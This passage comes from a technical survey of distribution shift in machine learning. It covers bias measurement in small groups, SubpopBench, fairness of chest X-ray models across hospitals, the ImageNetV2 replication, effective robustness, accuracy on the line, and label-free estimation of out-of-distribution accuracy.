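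Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the same problem affects many common measures of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups. Write $\mu_k$ for the true accuracy on group $k$, $Y_k$ for the measured accuracy and $\sigma_k$ for its standard error. With $K$ groups, the variance between the measured scores is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y_1,\dots,Y_K)\big]=\operatorname{Var}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

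The last term is noise, so subtracting an estimate of it gives an unbiased measure of the real differences. In the example with 16 groups, the measured variance would average 16 squared points, all of it noise. Bootstrapping, a standard way to compute a margin of error by resampling the data, adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. On a dataset of US incomes, the usual measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

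This bias can't explain much of the 36-point gap in CivilComments, because even the smallest group has 520 comments, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. Koh and colleagues tripled the test set and merged small identities to get groups this large. But merging can hide disparities, since "other religions" includes Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, and a model's accuracy could differ widely between comments that mention each of them.

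A real disparity can also go undetected when a group is small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a model's decisions about a group must be before a test can detect bias. If a model rejects half of all applicants and a group has only four members, even four rejections would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so no result could pass the usual 5% threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing framework for clinical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that finding no disparity with a weak test is not evidence of equal treatment. Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of false alarms, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reduces by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison.

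### SubpopBench

The largest comparison of methods for subpopulation shift is *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SubpopBench, a benchmark of 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The comparison covers more than 10,000 models trained with 20 methods. When the methods had no information about which group each example belonged to, standard training had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, and the best method had 66.2%.

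They describe each input as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and attributes $a$, such as a background or an identity mention. The probability of a label then has three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is assumed to be stable. Skewed training data can distort the second, through the attributes, or the third, through the classes. This gives four basic types of shift. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network normally and then refitted only its final layer, the classifier, on balanced data:

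| Type of shift | What is wrong with the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label, but not in the test data | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | One label is rare | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute is rare, whatever the label | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute is missing altogether | −0.4 |

Refitting helped with the first two types because the network had already learned useful features but weighted them badly. It can't supply features the network never learned. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with severe imbalance, a refitting method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On CivilComments, which SubpopBench classes as attribute and class imbalance, no method raised worst-group accuracy by more than 5.4 points.

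The choice of final model mattered as much as the training method. On six of the datasets, picking the model with the highest overall validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best possible choice. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A model that flags more patients misses fewer sick people in the worst-served group, but more of the people it flags are healthy.

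*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still reports results on nine of these datasets. But a high worst-group score can drop when the make-up of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest groups between training and testing, for example by altering the mix of bird species. A method called PDE, which had slightly outscored the paper's own method on unchanged data, lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy. This is another compounding shift, where a method handles a change in a group's size but not a change in its make-up.

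A group's score is also an average. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, point out that similar scores for two groups of patients can conceal large differences between the patients in each. Failures also don't always follow named groups. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that the model that performs best on average can be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

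### Does a model that is fair at one hospital stay fair at another?

Several members of the SubpopBench team tested this on chest X-rays. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. They mainly measured the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model labels as healthy. With standard training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

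Yang and colleagues could largely close the gaps between groups at the original hospital. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was 20 points. Group DRO closed it with little loss of overall performance, as did DANN, which they used to remove demographic information from the model's features.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute they examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, however, fairness between age groups in Boston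 correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with fairness elsewhere.

A gap can open because a shift affects one group more than another. In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no findings underdiagnosed men and women about equally. In Boston, underdiagnosis rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men:

$$\underbrace{3.2}_{\text{gap in Boston}}=\underbrace{0.1}_{\text{gap at Stanford}}+\underbrace{3.9}_{\text{rise for women}}-\underbrace{0.8}_{\text{rise for men}}.$$

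Measurements at Stanford alone could not have revealed this, but Yang and colleagues found a partial guide for developers who have data from only one hospital. Across 42 settings, choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps on external data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. They report p-values as small as $10^{-94}$, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 settings, so they exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The test is also narrow for race, because only one of the external datasets records it.

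For the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis rates between groups had larger differences in calibration, so a predicted risk of 20% was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in each group.

The size of the gap between groups depends on the kind of image. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports gaps below 2 points for skin images but a 43-point gap between age groups in detecting retinal disease.

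In a follow-up, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a foundation model that had learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. It detected several conditions about as well as radiologists did but had larger underdiagnosis gaps.

However, some of the study's largest gaps come from small samples. Among 48 findings in the Spanish data, the largest gap between men and women was 24.1 points, for a finding with only 102 images. If those images were split evenly between men and women and the model missed about 30% of them, the standard error would be about 9 points, so the reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0 looks far too narrow. The largest of 48 noisy gaps is also likely to be an overestimate. For breathing tubes in the neck, the reported gap between patients aged 18–40 and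 those over 80 is 100 points, based on 163 images. If ages were distributed as in the whole dataset, only about 14 of those images would be of patients aged 18–40.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found broadly similar performance on brain scans across age, sex and race. The main differences were between makes of scanner, one of which had supplied most of the pretraining data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of a method for retinal photographs. The simpler version did slightly better on familiar data, but as with the X-rays, the ranking reversed on different data. On photographs from a handheld camera, the fuller version had a macro F1 of 60.8, against 52.6 for the simpler one.

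Most developers don't yet collect the data needed to measure how much accuracy models lose on particular subpopulations. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models for fetal ultrasound. Only 27 tested a model at a new centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points.

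## Do gains on familiar data carry over to shifted data?

The accuracy drops described so far are mostly for single models. Developers usually choose among several models by comparing them on familiar data, because that is the data they have labels for. This is sensible if the best model on familiar data is also the best at a new hospital or on later satellite images. In that case, progress on standard test sets also helps under shift. The approach works very well on many benchmarks, where a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy often predicts its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to within a point or two, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

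### Collecting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet again

By 2019, researchers had been measuring image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years, those of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Anyone who tries many designs and keeps the ones with the best test scores may partly be selecting for luck on those particular images, a form of overfitting to the test set. To find out how much this mattered, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each dataset by repeating the original collection procedure.

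To build CIFAR-10.1, researchers drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, matched its keywords within each class, and had two of the team's graduate students take the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNetV2, the same team searched Flickr for images from a similar period and asked at least ten crowdworkers per image to select those that showed the target class. They then sampled 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ImageNet images.

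Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
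| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Write $A_S$ for a model's accuracy on the original test set $S$ and $A_P$ for its accuracy on the whole distribution $P$ behind that test set, with $S'$ and $Q$ for the new versions. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_P)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(A_P-A_Q)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(A_Q-A_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

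The generalization gap is sampling error in the new test set, and with 10,000 images it is very unlikely to exceed 2 points. The adaptivity gap is the part of a score that comes from overfitting to the original test images through tuning, the problem that prompted the study. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the original and new images.

A single model can't show how much of its drop comes from adaptivity and how much from distribution, but a long series of models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If overfitting had caused the drops, these models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and some should have fallen well down the rankings. But the rankings hardly changed, and the gains on the new images were larger. On ImageNet, the scores closely follow a line:

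$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2.$$

A model that scores 75% on the original test set should score about 63% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%. A gain of 5 points on the original test set becomes a gain of about 5.6 on the new one, so the drop between the two test sets shrinks from 12.0 points to 11.4. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the original test set corresponds to an expected gain of 1.69 points on the new one.

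Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the distribution gap. They acknowledge that overfitting could have inflated every model's original score by the same amount, because this would not change the rankings or the slope.

### How much harder were the new images?

The way Recht and colleagues sampled the new ImageNet images had a large effect on accuracy. They made three versions of the test set from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each:

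| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 |

The standard version of ImageNetV2 is the first of these. Its images were chosen to match the originals, which workers selected 71% of the time, so they should be about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. They explain it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips.

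The photographs had a similar problem, because each selection rate came from about ten workers and was therefore noisy. The Flickr pool also contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, so a new image with a high measured rate was more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet image with the same rate. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained. Most of the ImageNetV2 drop therefore seems to come from less clear images rather than a subtler failure to generalize.

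A difference in difficulty can also produce a straight line. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the CIFAR-10 half of the experiment, illustrates this with test sets that mix easy and hard images in different proportions. Suppose every model makes three times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones, and hard images make up 10% of the old test set and 40% of the new one. A model with an error rate of $e$ on easy images has an error rate of $0.9e+0.1\times3e=1.2e$ on the old set and $0.6e+0.4\times3e=1.8e$ on the new one. Every model's error rate rises by half, so a gain of one point on the old set corresponds to a gain of 1.5 points on the new one.

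The slope in this example is above 1 even though there is no overfitting. Harder images would spread out the models' accuracies with or without overfitting, so a slope above 1 can't rule out a small amount of it. The stability of the rankings is stronger evidence against overfitting.

### Effective and relative robustness

If accuracy on shifted data normally rises with accuracy on familiar data, a model can score high on shifted data without being unusually robust to shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models, $f_a$, which scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on shifted data, and $f_b$, which scores 90% and 76%. Model $f_b$ is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for $f_a$.

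To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a baseline $\beta$ to models trained in the standard way. It gives the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that baseline:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. With the ImageNet line above as the baseline, $f_a$ should score 68.6% on the shifted data and $f_b$ should score 79.7%. Their effective robustness is then +6.4 and −3.7 points.

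Effective robustness can be high for a useless model. Take a classifier on the ImageNet line, with scores of 80% and 68.6%, and replace half its answers with random guesses. Its scores fall to about 40% and 34.3%. The line predicts only 24.2% for a model with 40% ID accuracy, so this one has an effective robustness of about +10. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a robustness method turns a model $f$ into $f'$:

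$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f).$$

For the half-random classifier, this is −34 points. A worthwhile method should make both numbers positive.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They used 78 standard models to fit a baseline predicting accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on ImageNet, and it fitted well on most of the natural shifts. The share of variation it explained ($r^2$) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for a noisier set of video frames. Another 86 models used methods meant to improve robustness, but few of these rose far above the baseline on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped in several cases. Robustness to artificial noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness, meaning accuracy above the baseline,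 on ImageNetV2.

Some methods did well on one measure and badly on the other. Adversarial training trains a model to withstand tiny input changes designed to cause errors. On a test that takes the model's worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points in effective robustness but −8.5 in relative robustness. They were more accurate on this test than their ID accuracy would predict, but still less accurate than ordinary models.

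The shape of the baseline can depend on how the test images were chosen. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Models less accurate than this network score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit the two ranges separately. Newer models can quickly reach high accuracy on a test built from an older model's errors.

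### Thousands of models on the same line

These results all came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and close relatives. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern on many more shifts, including some from WILDS. For each shift they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, the settings, the amount of data and the random starting point.
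2. Test each model on ID data and on OOD data.
3. Plot the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

In all, the researchers trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 tests. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests.

They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale is useful because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages has to fail somewhere. Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 line, for example, predicts a negative score for any model below 43%. Probits have no upper or lower limit, and the fits are also noticeably tighter. The line becomes

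$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})+b.$$

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this equation to neural networks from Miller and colleagues' collection. For CIFAR-10.1, they found a slope $a$ of 0.842 and an offset $b$ of −0.216. The fit predicts that a model with 90% ID accuracy will score 80.6% on the new images, one with 95% will score 87.9%, and one with 99% will score 95.9%. So even when the slope is below 1 on the probit scale, accuracy can rise by more percentage points on the shifted data than on the ID data.

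Miller and colleagues report how well the line fits each shift. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the line predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (repeated collection) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (another repeated collection) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
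| CIFAR-10 | Original images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-rendered objects) | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The linear fit between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is nearly perfect for the repeated data collections and very good for satellite images. It is much looser for the wildlife cameras, and the Camelyon17 tumour data show no clear linear trend.

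Miller and colleagues then varied one aspect of training at a time. They changed model size, regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting) and optimization settings, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 as small as 1%. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the models stayed on the same line ($R^2=0.99$). A half-trained network has the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained one that matches its ID accuracy. This pattern also held for several other shifts, including FMoW.

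So none of these choices makes a model more robust than its ID accuracy predicts, but they do improve OOD accuracy. Baek and colleagues' fit for FMoW has a slope of 0.952 and an offset of −0.163, so a model that improves from 50% to 60% on familiar years should improve from 43.5% to 53.1% on later ones. Nearly the whole gain carries over, but accuracy on later years is still 6 to 7 points lower. Someone who wants the best model for later images can therefore choose by ID accuracy, but eliminating the drop requires a different kind of change.

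### Why the classical bound doesn't predict this

Learning theory has long had results that relate accuracy on two distributions. Their basic form is

$$|\text{acc}_P(f)-\text{acc}_Q(f)|\le d(P,Q),$$

where $d$ is some distance between the distributions. One choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single event. The bound then follows directly, since "the model is right" is an event and accuracy is its probability.

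If the total variation distance is 0.2, a model with 80% ID accuracy can score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the shifted data, and a model with 85% can score anywhere from 65% to 100%. The bound limits the drop, but it doesn't predict a trend or even which of the two models will do better. It can also allow any accuracy at all. This would happen if every satellite image contained some detail that revealed its year, because the distance between old and new images would then be 1. More refined bounds count only differences that matter to the classifiers being compared, but Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds also make OOD accuracy predictable only when it is close to ID accuracy. In the experiments, OOD accuracy was often far below ID accuracy and still highly predictable.

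### Possible explanations for the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and each image has a difficulty $\tau$. The classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging over the images gives

$$\text{accuracy}_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

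On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on the new set is a linear function of accuracy on the old one. The slope is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$ and the offset is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$, where subscripts 1 and 2 denote the old and new sets. Under this model, the CIFAR-10.1 fit (slope below 1, negative offset) means that the new images are harder on average and more varied in difficulty. But the model assumes that a single number can describe each classifier's skill, and that assumption is much of what needs explaining.

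Miller and colleagues derive a line from the data instead. In their model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs from the two classes cluster around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with equal noise $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|))$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$. Substituting the new values gives

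$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, and every linear classifier lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This is true however a developer arrived at $\theta$, which fits the finding that settings, training time and data size don't move models off the line.

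The derivation also suggests that the linear trend should fail if an adversary picks the direction of the shift to hurt particular models, or if pretraining data contain information about that direction. It can also fail if the noise changes shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

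However, this model describes linear classifiers on artificial data. Its line also has no offset, so a classifier with 50% accuracy on the old data also has 50% accuracy on the new data, but the fitted lines for CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW all have negative offsets.

Mania and Sra (2020) start from the errors that real classifiers make in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right about every image that the weaker ones get right. The images fall into four bands: 60% that all three classify correctly, 10% that only the better two do, 10% that only the best does, and 20% that none does. Under a shift, the bands change size. If both 10% bands grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models stay on a line when shifted accuracy is plotted against original accuracy. If the first 10% band grows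 to 40% and the second disappears, the scores could become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would lie 20 points above the line through the other two.

So the result is an approximate line if models make similar errors and the shift doesn't change the bands too unevenly. Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. For every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and for 76% of pairs, on less than 5%. If models with 60% and 70% accuracy made errors independently, the figure would be 18%. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the relevant bands shrank by at most 31% and grew by at most 38%, give or take a percentage point.

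With typical values, these conditions guarantee that three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% lie within 4.2 points of some line. The actual fit is closer, with all 66 models within about 1 point of the line on the probit scale. The probit scale may not be special, though, since two straight segments in ordinary percentages fit almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.997, against 0.998 for the probit line).

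This account rests on measured behaviour, but it doesn't explain why models make such similar errors. Mania and Sra don't know whether the cause is shared training data, shared kinds of model or something else. Their analysis suggests that a model could leave the line by correctly classifying different images from the ones its predecessors got right.

### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

To draw the line for a new hospital, a developer would need labels from that hospital, and could use those labels to measure accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without them, using the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers plotted the ID and OOD agreement of many pairs of neural networks on the probit scale. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement also followed one, with nearly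 the same slope and offset.

Their simpler method, ALine-S, measures how often each pair of models agrees on ID and OOD data, fits a line to these agreement rates, and applies that line to each model's ID accuracy. For FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an offset of −0.121. If a model has 60% ID accuracy, ALine-S predicts 54.8% accuracy on later images, while the true accuracy line gives 53.1%. A refined version, ALine-D, also adjusts each model's estimate using its OOD agreement with the other models. The table compares ALine-D with ATC, an earlier method based on a model's confidence in its answers.

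| Dataset | $R^2$ of agreement line | Average error of ALine-D (points) | Average error of ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The main advantage over ATC is that a developer can use unlabelled data to spot unreliable estimates, as with iWildCam and Camelyon17, where the agreement line fits badly. This check can miss errors, though. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line fits very well, but its slope is 0.839 while the accuracy line's is 0.768, and the estimates are off by nearly 4 points.

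ALine needs at least three models, but they can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. ALine works only for neural networks, because for other kinds of model the two lines have different slopes and offsets. Nobody has fully explained this.

Ranking models without labels seems easier than estimating their accuracy. Baek and colleagues also used agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy, and on the RxRx1 cell images the estimate was off by 8.7 points on average. Yet *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, reports that ranking models by agreement gave almost the right order on the same dataset (rank correlation 0.979). A developer who only has to choose a model may therefore not need an accurate estimate.

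*ALSA* (2025) introduces a newer estimator whose average error stayed below 10 points on every dataset tested, while each of the older methods exceeded that on at least one. No estimator of this kind can work for every shift, because a change in the labels alone, such as swapping "cat" and "dog", doesn't change the unlabelled data, so the estimate stays the same.

### Later checks

A line fitted to thousands of models can hide differences between the few that a developer is considering. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 shifts, such as snow, fog and cartoon style, at gradually increasing strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. ID and OOD accuracy were still related, but the slope varied from about 0.5 to 2.5 depending on the type and strength of the shift, and some rankings changed as a shift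 grew stronger. On the painting-style images, for example, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than competing models under a mild shift but more under a strong one. Most of the classifiers scored between 87% and 94% on unshifted pictures, so small departures from a line could change their order.

Larger models tended to lose less accuracy, and Dünkel and colleagues asked whether size itself was the reason. For DeiT3, a family of transformers in five sizes, they found a correlation of −0.358 between size and OOD accuracy after removing the effect of ID accuracy. So among models with equal ID accuracy, the larger ones did slightly worse, if anything. They conclude that larger models are more robust because of their higher ID accuracy, as accuracy on the line would predict.

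The conclusion may depend on which accuracy is used to measure performance on familiar data. Dünkel and colleagues seem to have used accuracy on ImageNet. On their own generated pictures without shift, the smallest and largest DeiT3 models both score 92%, but under the strongest shift the smallest scores 77% and the largest 81%. By that comparison, the larger model loses less accuracy than its unshifted score would suggest, though five models are too few to settle the question.

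In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that gains on ImageNet show progress on image classification in general only under extra assumptions, for which researchers need separate evidence. Some of that evidence comes from ImageNot, another image dataset. Six algorithms trained from scratch on it showed gains similar to those on ImageNet.

Results on practical tasks are less encouraging. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, evaluated pretrained models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. This is a harder test than the experiments of Miller and colleagues, because the task changes along with the images. A team choosing a pretrained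 network for camera traps should therefore compare candidates on camera-trap photos.

The pattern may also depend on the metric. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data from several sources with different label proportions, which change between training and testing. ID worst-group accuracy didn't reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy, though the size of the shift did. But the comparison used five runs that differed only in random seed. Such similar models probably cover too narrow a range of accuracy to show a linear trend like the one Miller and colleagues found across architectures and amounts of training data.

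## When do gains on familiar data fail to carry over?

The WILDS tumour data are the clearest exception to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues trained many image networks and some simpler models on patches from the training hospitals. Among the models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the relationship. Strong data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, greatly reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. Another possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike. A stain that confuses a model on one patch will probably confuse it on thousands of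 others, so OOD accuracy can change in large jumps.

### When the training data don't settle what a model learns

Suppose tumour patches at the three training hospitals differ from normal ones in both the shape of the cell nuclei and the shade of purple. A model that relies on shape and a model that relies on shade might both score 95% there. Standard training doesn't favour either, so which one it produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting point. At a fourth hospital with a different stain, only the model that relies on shape still works. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and objective allow several solutions that are equally good on familiar data but not elsewhere. Besides staining, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) mentions traces of how the samples were collected as a possible spurious feature in this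 dataset.

In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues published a large study in which they fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and plotted ID against OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe four patterns in those plots and add a fifth:

| Pattern across models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and better models are better everywhere |
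| Vertical line (same ID accuracy, different OOD accuracy) | Underspecification |
| Flat line at low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing the models learned carries over |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, on a task where ID accuracy also varies |
| Falling line | Features that raise ID accuracy lower OOD accuracy |

Wenzel and colleagues never observed out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. They advised anyone who wants a more robust model to focus on improving ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues suspected that such declines did occur and that earlier studies had missed them.

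### Falling lines in the tumour data

Teney and colleagues took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained from different random starting points on the tumour data. They froze each network except for its last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into a prediction. They retrained that layer from scratch ten times per network, each time with a different random seed, and saved it after each of ten passes through the data. This produced 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.

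These classifiers were all rather similar, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. Write $h$ for the features of an image and $g_i$ for the $i$-th classifier. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ describes how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each feature. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\ \sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

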